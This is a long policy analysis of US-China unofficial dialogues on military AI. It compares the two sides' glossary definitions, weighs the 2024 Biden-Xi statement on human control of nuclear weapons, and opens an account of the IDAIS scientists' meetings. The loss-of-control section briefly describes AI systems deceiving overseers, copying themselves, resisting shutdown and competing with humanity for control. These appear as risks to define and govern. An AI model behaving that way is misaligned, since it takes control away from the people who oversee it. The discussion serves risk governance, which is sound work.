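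Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. The teams started with simple cases, such as an AI-enabled conventional weapon that goes off by accident, and moved on to disinformation and the use of AI in nuclear crises. Schneider wrote the cases so that nobody could tell whether the country at fault was China or the United States. This allowed participants who would otherwise have felt obliged to defend the Chinese or American military to discuss what either should do after an accident.

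When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side, trying to keep a mistake from escalating. The teams also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choice of subject because each team tended to write about what it feared most. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human involved. This is encouraging but not very informative, since experts playing a game with colleagues they like have little reason to escalate, and a commander who thinks an attack is coming might choose differently.

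In later rounds, the experts tried to decide which dangers matter most. In Dubai, they worked on a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers. They also played out scenarios in which non-state actors threatened national security and an AI system behaved inconsistently, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

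*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper by members of both delegations, shows how hard it is to rank the risks. Melanie Sisson, an American participant, divides a crisis into four phases. A technical failure or a government's decision starts it, a military platform acts, the action does harm, and the injured state responds, perhaps with AI systems that can fail in turn. Governments would ideally begin with the risks that have the highest product of probability and seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could instead count the scenarios in which each kind of system causes a crisis, or start with the systems closest to deployment. Sisson sees no reason to trust any of these methods more than the others. Sun Chenghao of CISS prefers to deal with nearly finished systems first while watching for less mature ones that advance suddenly.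 This is sensible, but the two countries would still have to agree on which systems are nearly finished, and they keep much of that information secret.

### Why the teams wrote two lists

The teams set up a working group on terminology after realising that they lacked shared definitions. According to CISS, the Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 of these had received a "joint interpretation" by February 2023. The teams eventually published a parallel glossary, in which each side defined the same terms separately for comparison, rather than the single agreed text that "joint interpretation" suggests.

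The participants had no authority to define terms for their armed forces, but they could report how their governments already used those terms. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams compared definitions from official agencies and did not look for a lowest common denominator. A shared definition of "autonomous weapon", for example, might have had to be so vague that each government could keep its own meaning, which would have hidden the difference from readers.

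Some terms have no counterpart. For American officers, a "decision point" is a point in space and time at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team offers "decision-making" as the nearest concept, and describes a commander who receives an order, works out what the superior intends, assesses the situation and then decides what the troops should do. A translator would probably use the same English words for both. Dong Ting, who joined the working group in 2023, said in the Brookings webinar that the group's purpose was to find out why the two sides define things differently, and gave "meaningful human control" as an example.

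The participants have not given up on shared definitions, though. Xiao was encouraged by the glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions, and asked why China and the United States could not agree on a joint glossary too. The notes for CISS's podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026) still list the importance of "shared terminology" as a topic. In the joint paper with Sisson, Kahl proposes "mutual definitions" of dangerous military actions, such as intentionally disrupting or destroying the function of a system. Separate glossaries are enough for understanding a rival's position, but a treaty or an incident hotline would need a shared one.

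The teams discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. They published the two lists that August. In February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms about AI risks, and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Both teams published the results in March. The American glossary, Brookings (2024), gained one more term on 20 January 2026, presumably "loss of control", since CISS published its own definition of it that day.

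### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The American team takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's directive on the subject. Such a weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they don't need a person in order to attack. The definition is morally neutral, and the Pentagon doesn't forbid these weapons, but it requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

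CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) has no equivalent one-sentence definition. The Chinese team relies on a paper that the Chinese government submitted to United Nations talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into the "unacceptable" and the "acceptable" and proposes to prohibit the first group and regulate the second. An unacceptable weapon has five features:

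- It is lethal.
- It operates without any human intervention or control during the entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has been activated.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by interacting with its environment and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always remain under human control, allow human intervention at any time and comply with the laws of war.

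A drone might circle over a battlefield, search for enemy radars, choose one and dive into it while an operator watches on a screen. The operator can call off the attack but doesn't have to approve it. The American team would consider the drone an autonomous weapon regardless of the operator's override. It can't belong to the Chinese "unacceptable" class, because the operator can stop it. It also attacks only radars and learns nothing in flight. If the operator's power to intervene counts as human control, the drone is acceptable under the Chinese classification.

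If the two governments agreed to ban "autonomous weapons" and each applied its own side's text, the Americans would have to give up the radar-hunting drone, along with ship defences that automatically shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor watches. The Chinese would have to give up only weapons with all five features. An army would seem to have little reason to want a weapon that kills indiscriminately, changes in ways nobody predicted and can't be switched off, so the ban would barely restrict China. Under the Chinese text, a government that did want one could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. If China then deployed the drone, Washington would accuse it of cheating, and Beijing would reply that it was complying, which would be true under its own definition.

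Negotiators would probably notice a discrepancy this large before signing, but it is more likely to mislead people earlier, when an American official hears that China favours a ban and thinks Beijing is offering far more than it is. That official would be missing a reservation in the Chinese government's paper, that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defence. The two lists put that reservation next to the Pentagon's definition, where an American reader is more likely to see it.

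The Chinese classes also leave a gap. If the enemy jams the drone's radio link, the operator can no longer call it off. The drone is then no longer "acceptable", because nobody can intervene, but it isn't "unacceptable" either, because it doesn't learn or kill indiscriminately. The Chinese government wrote that unacceptable weapons should have these five features but "not be limited to" them, which could mean that the list is incomplete or that a weapon needs more features to qualify. A treaty would have to settle this, and the question would come up often because jamming is common in modern war.

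### Human control and the timing of a decision

The Chinese seem more permissive than the Americans judging by their definitions of autonomous weapons, but less permissive judging by their definitions of "meaningful human control".

The American definition comes from a primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two researchers on military technology. It requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also have been designed and tested so that properly trained people can control it effectively. An officer who sends the drone into an area known to contain enemy radars and no civilians could meet all these conditions before launch, and the definition doesn't require anyone to approve the strike itself.

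The Chinese team explains that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. It understands the term to mean that a human must confirm the weapon's actions at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, so that the decision doesn't depend only on sensors or software. The drone doesn't meet this standard because its operator only has the option to object. A weapon may therefore fall outside the Chinese glossary's "unacceptable" class and still lack meaningful human control.

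The two passages contradict each other less than they seem to, because the lenient classification comes from the Chinese government and the strict standard comes from the scholars. An American who mistook the strict standard for Beijing's position would expect too much of Beijing. Treating Horowitz and Scharre's definition as Pentagon policy would be equally risky, because the official American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is a separate entry. The lists contain no official definition of "meaningful human control" that either military could apply if the two presidents endorsed the term.

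Under another Chinese entry, "chain of decision", the AI system confirms that a target is a legitimate object of attack under the laws of war. Humans may then review the system's decision, but the entry doesn't specify how much time or information they get. Sun warns in the joint paper that the human role in many supposedly supervised systems amounts to symbolic approval. Even the stricter Chinese standard could fail in this way if an officer has two seconds to confirm each strike and no information except the computer's recommendation.

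### Loss of control

The American glossary sets unusual thresholds for some risk terms. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of a nation's population or immediately makes at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An existential risk has the same thresholds, applied to the whole world. Many AI risk researchers reserve "existential" for human extinction or a disaster from which civilisation never recovers, so an American general and an American AI researcher might also mean different things by the word.

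The definitions of "loss of control" are closer to each other than those of "autonomous weapon". In the American glossary, the term means that humans can't direct or oversee an AI system. The causes may include misalignment, a mismatch between the system's aims and those of the people responsible for it, or a capacity for deception, self-improvement or self-replication. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), written by the military lawyer Li Qiang, reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Li proposes that control is lost when a system doesn't operate according to the objectives humans intended, or when humans can't effectively oversee it and intervene.

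The "or" makes the Chinese definition broader. Imagine that an AI system managing a power grid cuts off a city because somebody specified its goal badly, and that engineers shut the system down a minute later. The system has departed from its intended objectives, so Li would count this as a loss of control. The Americans would not, because the engineers could direct the system throughout. Li also includes a case in which extremists use a model's knowledge to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The model in this case may be doing exactly what its user asked, and American experts would usually call it misuse. (The English version of the passage contains a slip, warning of what could happen "without insufficient management", which reverses the meaning of the Chinese.)

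The two sides agree most about the extreme case. Li quotes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes an AI that suddenly becomes much more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control. The American definition doesn't mention self-awareness, but it covers an AI that copies and improves itself until nobody can direct it. This overlap is useful because it means neither team regards the subject as science fiction or a purely American worry. According to CISS (2026), participants in the fourteenth round discussed how to keep AI systems from escaping control as well as how to define the term.

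The differences would still cause trouble in a confidence-building measure. If the two governments promised to notify each other of "loss-of-control incidents", the power cut would count under China's definition but not under the American one. Chinese officials might then conclude that the Americans were hiding accidents, and American officials might think Chinese AI was dangerously unreliable. Drafters could avoid this by describing the events to be reported, such as a system copying itself without permission or resisting being shut down.

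Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group and helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. It has "effective control" only if it gave direct orders for the action in question. If the tests are applied to an AI system instead of an armed group, the operator of the radar-hunting drone may have overall control but not effective control, because the operator ran the mission but never ordered the particular strike. The analogy is more useful for deciding who is responsible for an attack than whether anyone could have prevented it.

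### Strategic stability

The American team defines strategic stability as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. The definition covers every kind of force, so the condition would not hold if China's leaders had good reason to think they could win a quick conventional war against the United States, even if both nuclear arsenals were perfectly safe.

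The Chinese glossary of August 2024 has no entry for the term. An essay by Qi Haotian of Peking University, who worked on the glossary, is a better guide to Chinese usage. It appears in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. Qi is mainly concerned with second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before it lost them. Qi therefore wants to support stability with pledges not to use nuclear weapons first.

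An American could accept Qi's account of the danger, because a country that expects to lose its missiles has an incentive to strike. They would disagree about what else threatens stability and what to do about it. In a discussion of AI and strategic stability, an American official might raise a possible attack on Taiwan, while a Chinese official might raise the American surveillance systems that could track China's missiles. Each could think the other was changing the subject. Chinese usage is probably broader than second strikes alone, since Qi's essay is one scholar's argument rather than a definition, and Qi elsewhere describes false information as a shock to strategic stability.

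### What the participants say they agreed

Brookings lists several understandings the teams had reached by the spring of 2024. Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, which require armies to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Such weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, a principle that Biden and Xi endorsed that November.

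The glossaries make the second of these look weaker. An American could say that the officer who launched the drone exercised appropriate oversight, a Chinese scholar could answer that control requires a person to confirm the strike, and both would be keeping to the agreement. The nuclear principle is more specific because it specifies the decision and who makes it, but it leaves open how much a president may rely on a computer's advice.

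Xiao said in the webinar that the teams had achieved their original aims and built understanding and trust "among our experts", but that tension between the governments had limited their progress. New sanctions sometimes made it harder to meet. The experts had also wanted to establish confidence-building measures, but acknowledged that declining trust and technological competition made these less certain.

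### Interest and trust

Edelman says the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, while Xiao thinks official progress needs a minimum of trust. In the joint paper with Sisson, Xiao goes further and argues that "rebuilding basic mutual trust is the only viable path forward" for confidence-building measures on AI. The two countries are in a security dilemma, in which the steps each takes to make itself safer frighten the other. The United States restricts technology exports to protect its security, and China sees the restrictions as an attempt to stop its development. Xiao wants both sides to stop treating competition as a struggle for survival, to state the areas where cooperation is impossible, and to avoid constantly expanding them.

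The dialogue's history mostly supports Edelman. The dialogue began during Donald Trump's first presidency, when relations were already bad, and continued under Biden and into Trump's second term. It could hardly have started if it had required the governments to trust each other. The glossaries required even less trust, because each team could publish its own definitions without trusting the other's.

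Xiao's argument is stronger for promises about weapons. Kahl points out in the same paper that civilian and military networks may run the same software, and that an observer can't easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. So an inspector might have to examine the software itself, which would expose secrets and help the other side find weaknesses. Some of Kahl's proposals avoid this difficulty, such as exchanging the principles each military uses to test its systems. But Kahl also suggests that both countries promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, and a government might not discover a violation until a crisis. Such a promise does need some trust, or at least a strong belief that breaking it would be too dangerous for the other side as well.

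But rivals can accomplish a fair amount without the trust that Xiao considers the only path forward. They can define terms, compare tests, agree on how to contact each other after an accident, and give notice of exercises that the other side would see anyway. Keeping such arrangements for several years might create the trust that Xiao wants first. Meserole describes something similar among the participants, who came to trust each other by writing memos and playing games rather than by settling the quarrel between their governments.

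### Are the two teams equally independent?

Critics can object that the Chinese experts are less independent of their government than the definition of Track II implies. Fourteen people wrote the first Chinese glossary, and two of them, Zhu Qichao and Xie Haibin, were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Some members of the Chinese team are also unnamed, which makes it even harder to judge who is taking part.

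The Americans have connections too. Kahl used to run Pentagon policy, Sellitto works for a company with a stake in how governments regulate AI, and the American glossary takes many of its definitions from Pentagon documents. But an American professor can usually attack the president's AI policy in public and keep the job, and doing the equivalent in China is much riskier. In the joint paper, Xiao criticises American export controls at some length but doesn't call any Chinese policy a mistake.

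The Chinese participants do more than repeat the government line. Their definition of meaningful human control is stricter than the official one for weapons, and they disagree among themselves about technology. The moderator of the 2025 webinar suggested that the Chinese were more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas). Lu agreed that current methods would not lead there but stressed that this was a personal view. Xiao then pointed out that some Chinese scientists strongly believed the opposite. The participants seem less free to criticise Beijing than to disagree about engineering.

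Defenders of the dialogue can reply that closeness to the state is useful. Someone who knows the official documents can explain what Beijing means by "unacceptable" weapons better than an independent philosopher can. Closeness may also help American ideas reach the Chinese military, since a professor at a military university probably meets officers who write doctrine, while an American academic may have to go through a former colleague to reach officials.

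Jiang (2026) describes an earlier case that is evidence against assuming that this happens. The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a joint report in 2021 on cyberattacks and nuclear command systems. Chinese strategists worried that a country under cyberattack might not know who was responsible or what the attacker wanted, and could escalate by mistake. The unofficial dialogue called for attention to the problem, but Jiang finds that its points were not reflected in US-China policy. The Chinese participants in that project were presumably as well connected as those at Tsinghua. Connections may get a paper to an official, but that official and their counterpart in Washington still need a reason to act on it. On the American side, Edelman told the Brookings podcast that Track II could not claim more access than Track I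 and could only hope to contribute better ideas.

### Official use of the glossaries

Neither government is known to have cited either glossary in an official text or adopted a definition from one. Brookings describes its definitions as interim and unofficial, and expects official policy to supersede them. Most of the visible influence has gone from the governments to the dialogue. The Americans copied the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Chinese copied their government's five features.

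Forrest claimed more in the webinar, crediting the "publication of a common glossary" with the progress on human control of nuclear weapons. But the teams published two glossaries in August 2024, not a common one, and neither had an entry on nuclear command. The participants had discussed the nuclear principle separately and agreed on it before either glossary appeared.

The trade press article *US and China Set for September AI Talks Amid Security Tensions* reported that the first objective of the official talks planned for September 2026 might be to establish common terminology. If so, officials would save time by starting from the two glossaries, which already show where the definitions conflict.

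It would be hard to prove that they had done so. If a future agreement used the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, the drafters could have taken it directly from the Pentagon. An official text that defined catastrophic risk as permanent harm to 20% of a nation's population would be much better evidence. So would a draft that kept Li's two-part definition of loss of control, especially if someone who wrote it had been in Munich.

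## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons: did unofficial talks lead to it?

By the spring of 2024, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed nearly the same principle at a summit in Lima. No other idea from the unofficial dialogues on AI matches an official text so closely, and several participants have claimed some credit for the leaders' statement. But the American government had already held this policy for years and had been pressing China to adopt it.

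### What the two presidents affirmed

The two governments described the meeting separately and signed no joint document. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains the same phrase but uses "stressed" instead of "affirmed".

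The American readout also called for caution in developing military AI, which the first Chinese account left out. A Chinese spokesperson added it less than four hours later, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), and changed "stressed" to "affirmed". The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* suggested that Beijing's reluctance might explain why the nuclear line came at the end of the first account's main body. The line's placement is thin evidence of reluctance, because the spokesperson repeated the line and added to it so soon afterward.

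The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI. The surrounding sentences connect it to AI, as does the explanation that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave reporters (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The statement also sets no limits on AI in early warning or decision support. Suppose an AI system analyses satellite and radar data and reports incoming enemy missiles, another recommends a response, and the president has a few minutes to accept or reject it. If the president accepts, a human has made the decision and the country has kept its commitment, even if the first system mistook something harmless for an attack. The statement also doesn't settle whether a leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system in advance still controls the decision. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Dead Hand, which reportedly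 remains in use (The Washington Times, 2024).

The United States had already promised more than this in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which committed it to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision. That would cover at least some early warning. China made no such commitment in Lima, although press reports sometimes imply that it did. For example, the Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) described an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would be much broader than what the presidents affirmed, because command and control includes the sensors and communications that leaders rely on.

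### A promise that nobody can check

Neither China nor the United States can inspect the other's launch procedures. Five months before the summit, China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) warned that even parallel statements by the two would be hard to verify and enforce. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* said that the statement is not binding and that a formal agreement would still have to define autonomy.

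The two governments also seem to have given up little by making the promise. An expert quoted in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) said that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Sullivan said in Lima that he did not think anyone was about to give AI that control.

The best reply came before the summit, in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress created. The commission conceded that such commitments would not be verifiable but argued that they could still be stabilising. The report's chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argues that countries have less incentive to automate their launch systems if they are confident that others are not doing so. The chapter calls this a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game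 each country would do better to automate whatever the other did, so a promise that nobody could check would change nothing. The argument works if the countries are instead in what game theorists call an assurance game, where each prefers human control as long as the other keeps it too, and would automate only out of fear. Even an unverifiable promise can help there, because a country that expects the other to keep its word has no reason to break its own.

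The assurance game probably describes nuclear launch decisions better. Leaders rarely want to give up control of their most dangerous weapons, and a country whose missiles would survive an attack gains little by firing them a few minutes sooner. A country that expected to lose its leaders and most of its missiles in a first strike might be willing to give up some control to fire sooner.

Sullivan (2026) also denied that the statement was easy to get, writing in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China had to distance itself from Moscow to agree. Sullivan thought the statement was significant because it showed that the two countries could manage a risk together while competing.

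Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, is less hopeful about what could follow. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls the statement sensible and important but not a template for harder agreements. McGuire expects nuclear weapons to be the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

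MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the US and Chinese governments never bargained over the policy of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They say each government supported it for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only when and where to announce it. If that is right, the unofficial talks can't have been the source of either government's policy, though they might have helped persuade China to announce it.

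### From American policy to joint statement

The main public events came in this order:

- March 2021: The National Security Commission on AI urges Washington to affirm its existing policy that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
- 2022: The United States, Britain and France commit themselves to human control in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
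- June 2023: Sullivan announces that the White House will seek a global accord on the subject, as the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks* reports.
- November 2023: Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold official talks on AI. They set up no formal talks on nuclear command, but Sullivan is to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*.
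- April 2024: Brookings reports the understanding between its team and Tsinghua's.
- 2 May 2024: Paul Dean, a State Department official, says that Washington would welcome a Chinese and Russian statement like the American, British and French ones, in NDTV's *US Urges China, Russia To Declare Only Humans, Not AI, Control Nuclear*.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva, where China does not accept the American position.
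- May 2024: Experts and retired officers from both countries meet in Thailand.
- October 2024: Biden issues an explicit prohibition in a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima.

China's refusal in Geneva became public in June, when Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council described it at a conference. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had also declined to sign a text on the subject from a meeting in Seoul a couple of months earlier. The Chinese government was still refusing after the scholars had agreed, so their agreement was not enough to change its position.

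However, a country can refuse to endorse an American principle without wanting machines to launch missiles. Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said at the conference where Chhabra spoke that China was reluctant to discuss its growing arsenal but might be willing to talk about AI. He thought both countries understood some of the dangers AI posed to nuclear command.

The unofficial talks may have changed Chinese views before then. In 2021 the commission reported that Chinese representatives in Track II dialogues had been "hesitant to state" that China would make such a commitment. By April 2024, the Chinese participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had accepted the principle. Both reports predate the Lima statement, so neither was written to claim credit for it.

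The Chinese experts' apparent shift from hesitation in 2021 to later agreement has two possible explanations. The Americans may have persuaded the experts, who then took the idea home. Or the Chinese government's view may have softened first, leaving its scholars free to agree. The second explanation is at least as likely, because Chinese scholars with links to the military would take a risk by endorsing a position on nuclear weapons that their government opposed. The commission also did not name the dialogues it meant, so the people who hesitated in 2021 may not be the ones who agreed later.

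### The meeting in Thailand

American participants described the Thailand meeting in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. They included Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior official who asked to remain anonymous.

DefenseScoop did not name the organiser, but it was very probably INHR, a non-governmental organisation whose president is Eric Richardson. The Americans went to Thailand hoping to finish standards for testing military AI. That December, after nearly two years of Track II discussion, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a paper on this subject. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, refers readers to INHR for the full text. INHR's *Influence of AI technology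 and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025) also dates the organisation's dialogue to 2018, about when AI entered the series that DefenseScoop describes. INHR's speakers there included a retired associate professor from a National Defense University and a Russian from the foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy.

The series may have started under another host. When Shanahan joined around 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* came from a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and international experts. The centre describes these experts in much the same words as CNAS uses for the later group.

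The participants had learned from simulations why testing mattered. In one, an algorithm's mistake caused a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, to kill a pilot from the other. The participants soon realised that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already worked on safety standards and openness. In Thailand the Americans wanted to agree on how to investigate such incidents, so that each country could trust the other to withdraw a faulty weapon until it was fixed. When participants discussed acceptable error rates at an earlier meeting, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75% and, perhaps joking, said this would mean "one dead American". If this person was a serving official, the talks were sometimes closer to Track 1.5.

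None of this concerned who may order a nuclear launch, and neither do any of the 22 practices in the finished paper, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation). The paper does recommend that militaries look for potentially catastrophic errors in "strategic command and control systems" and test whether operators can really supervise the AI that supports critical decisions. The presidents left these matters, among others, open in Lima, so the Thailand group was working on a useful addition to their statement but is unlikely to have been its source. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already reported their understanding, and the Americans planned to take up chemical and biological weapons next.

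The Thailand meeting is more useful as evidence of how information reaches governments. The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices beforehand and planned to meet them again afterwards. An anonymous participant said that former officials can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". The former senior official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would reach Beijing faster. DefenseScoop published these descriptions six months before the nuclear statement in Lima, so the participants could not have been claiming credit for it.

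### Shanahan's claim and Sullivan's account

Shanahan told KPBS that only years of quiet Track II dialogue "on this very topic" had made the Lima statement possible. The reporters wrote only that informal discussions helped prepare the agreement, which is a weaker claim, since the talks could easily have helped without being necessary. Shanahan did not identify the meetings or anyone who took the idea to the Chinese government. Sarah Beran gave an insider's account from the White House of how Track II helped restart the military talks, but nobody has given a comparable account of the nuclear statement.

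The anonymous participant also thought that AI probably would not have been on the agenda at Woodside in November 2023 without Track II, because officials had to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. That may be true of some officials, but the presidents had other reasons to discuss AI. By then, ChatGPT had been public for a year, and both countries had just signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit.

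Colin Kahl, who leads the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, was more careful. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), he described human control of nuclear launches as an area of agreement that had emerged in the dialogue, and was proud that the presidents had endorsed it. His account is accurate whether or not the dialogue led to the endorsement. On the Brookings podcast in July 2026, Ryan Hass asked David Edelman how to answer sceptics of Track II. Edelman did not mention Lima, which would have been the obvious example, though perhaps he was being discreet.

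Sullivan attributes the statement to "more than a year of negotiation" between the governments. In the same essay, he calls Track II discussions valuable and says they should continue, but he does not credit them with any part in the statement and thinks they cannot replace direct talks. Sullivan led the negotiation, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but the public record fits his account fairly well. Washington announced its aim in June 2023 and kept raising it. On the day of the summit, Reuters reported in a story carried by ThePrint that the United States had pressed China for months to discuss nuclear arms. Sullivan also went to Beijing in August 2024, between the refusal in Geneva and the agreement in Lima, and met Wang and Xi.

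American pressure does not explain why China gave in when it did. When reporters in Lima asked Sullivan about this, he said, "I can't speak to their decision-making." He later told The Times that Chinese leaders naturally see an American proposal to restrict any capability as a trap. If so, the unofficial talks could have helped, because Chinese experts who had examined the idea for years could have assured officials that it was harmless, much as Soviet scientists may have done with missile defence. But Beijing may simply have preferred a statement by two equal presidents to a principle that Washington and its allies had written. Xi may also have wanted to steady relations before Donald Trump took office.

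The Chinese organisers do not seem to have expected a breakthrough. In April, Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two governments were unlikely to discuss military AI specifically, and that broader AI governance was more likely to reach the official agenda. If Beijing was already using their dialogue to prepare a nuclear statement, they either did not know or concealed it.

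### What the evidence supports

Publications from before the summit show that Track II participants discussed the principle, that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on it, and that the American policy was older than that agreement. The commission's 2021 report also shows that an American public body learned about Chinese attitudes through Track II, although in that case it learned that the Chinese were hesitant.

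The evidence that the dialogues reached the two governments comes mostly from participants and organisers. It is fairly credible, because several of them described the contacts before the 2024 statement, when they had no success to explain. But nobody has published what they told officials about nuclear weapons. Shanahan's stronger claim, that the statement would have been impossible without the dialogues, has no support beyond his word. The dialogues probably made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but they are much less likely to have been necessary, because Washington had long been asking openly for the same thing.

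Some of the records that could settle this question exist. According to Xiao and Zhu, Brookings and Tsinghua invited official observers to their dialogue and sent summary reports to government departments. Those reports would show whether and when the teams passed on the nuclear understanding. Pentagon notes from the meetings before and after Thailand would show whether the subject came up in them. If the negotiators' drafts used wording that first appeared in a Track II memo, that would be good evidence that the negotiators drew on the unofficial talks. Drafts that began with the American commitment of 2022 would support Sullivan's account.

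The most useful document would be a Chinese memo, written between May and November 2024, advising Xi or Wang to accept what their diplomats had refused in Geneva. It might cite the scholars' work, or it might discuss only Russia, Trump and the summit. The Chinese government is unlikely to release such a document soon. The public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, but classified papers about nuclear weapons may stay closed much longer.

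## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: scientists who publish joint statements

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) end each meeting by signing a consensus statement, which is published with their names. Anyone can read what they agreed and when, and look for the same ideas in later government documents, although the discussions remain private.

Most participants are computer scientists, and they write more about what AI systems might do than about how armies might use them. Because they address governments openly, they can't offer the deniability that makes a closed dialogue useful for testing proposals. They are closer to an epistemic community, since they agree on a danger and want governments to act on it.

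Four people started the series in 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have both won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. The Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk co-founded, organises the dialogues. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*.

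The main Chinese partners are the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both co-hosted the 2025 dialogue, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The series overlaps with the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed the 2024 and 2025 statements, and the Berggruen Institute, which helps fund the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, co-hosted IDAIS in Venice. The series isn't purely Track II, since an executive of Singapore's communications regulator signed the Venice statement.

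### From Ditchley to London

Nineteen people signed the first statement, after a meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre, contains the text. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above some level of capability and to require independent audits of frontier developers. They also called for "red lines", and wanted operators to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. But they did not name any red lines or say how capable a model had to be before its owner had to register it. The only number they gave was for safety spending, which they said should be at least a third of leading developers' AI research and development budgets.

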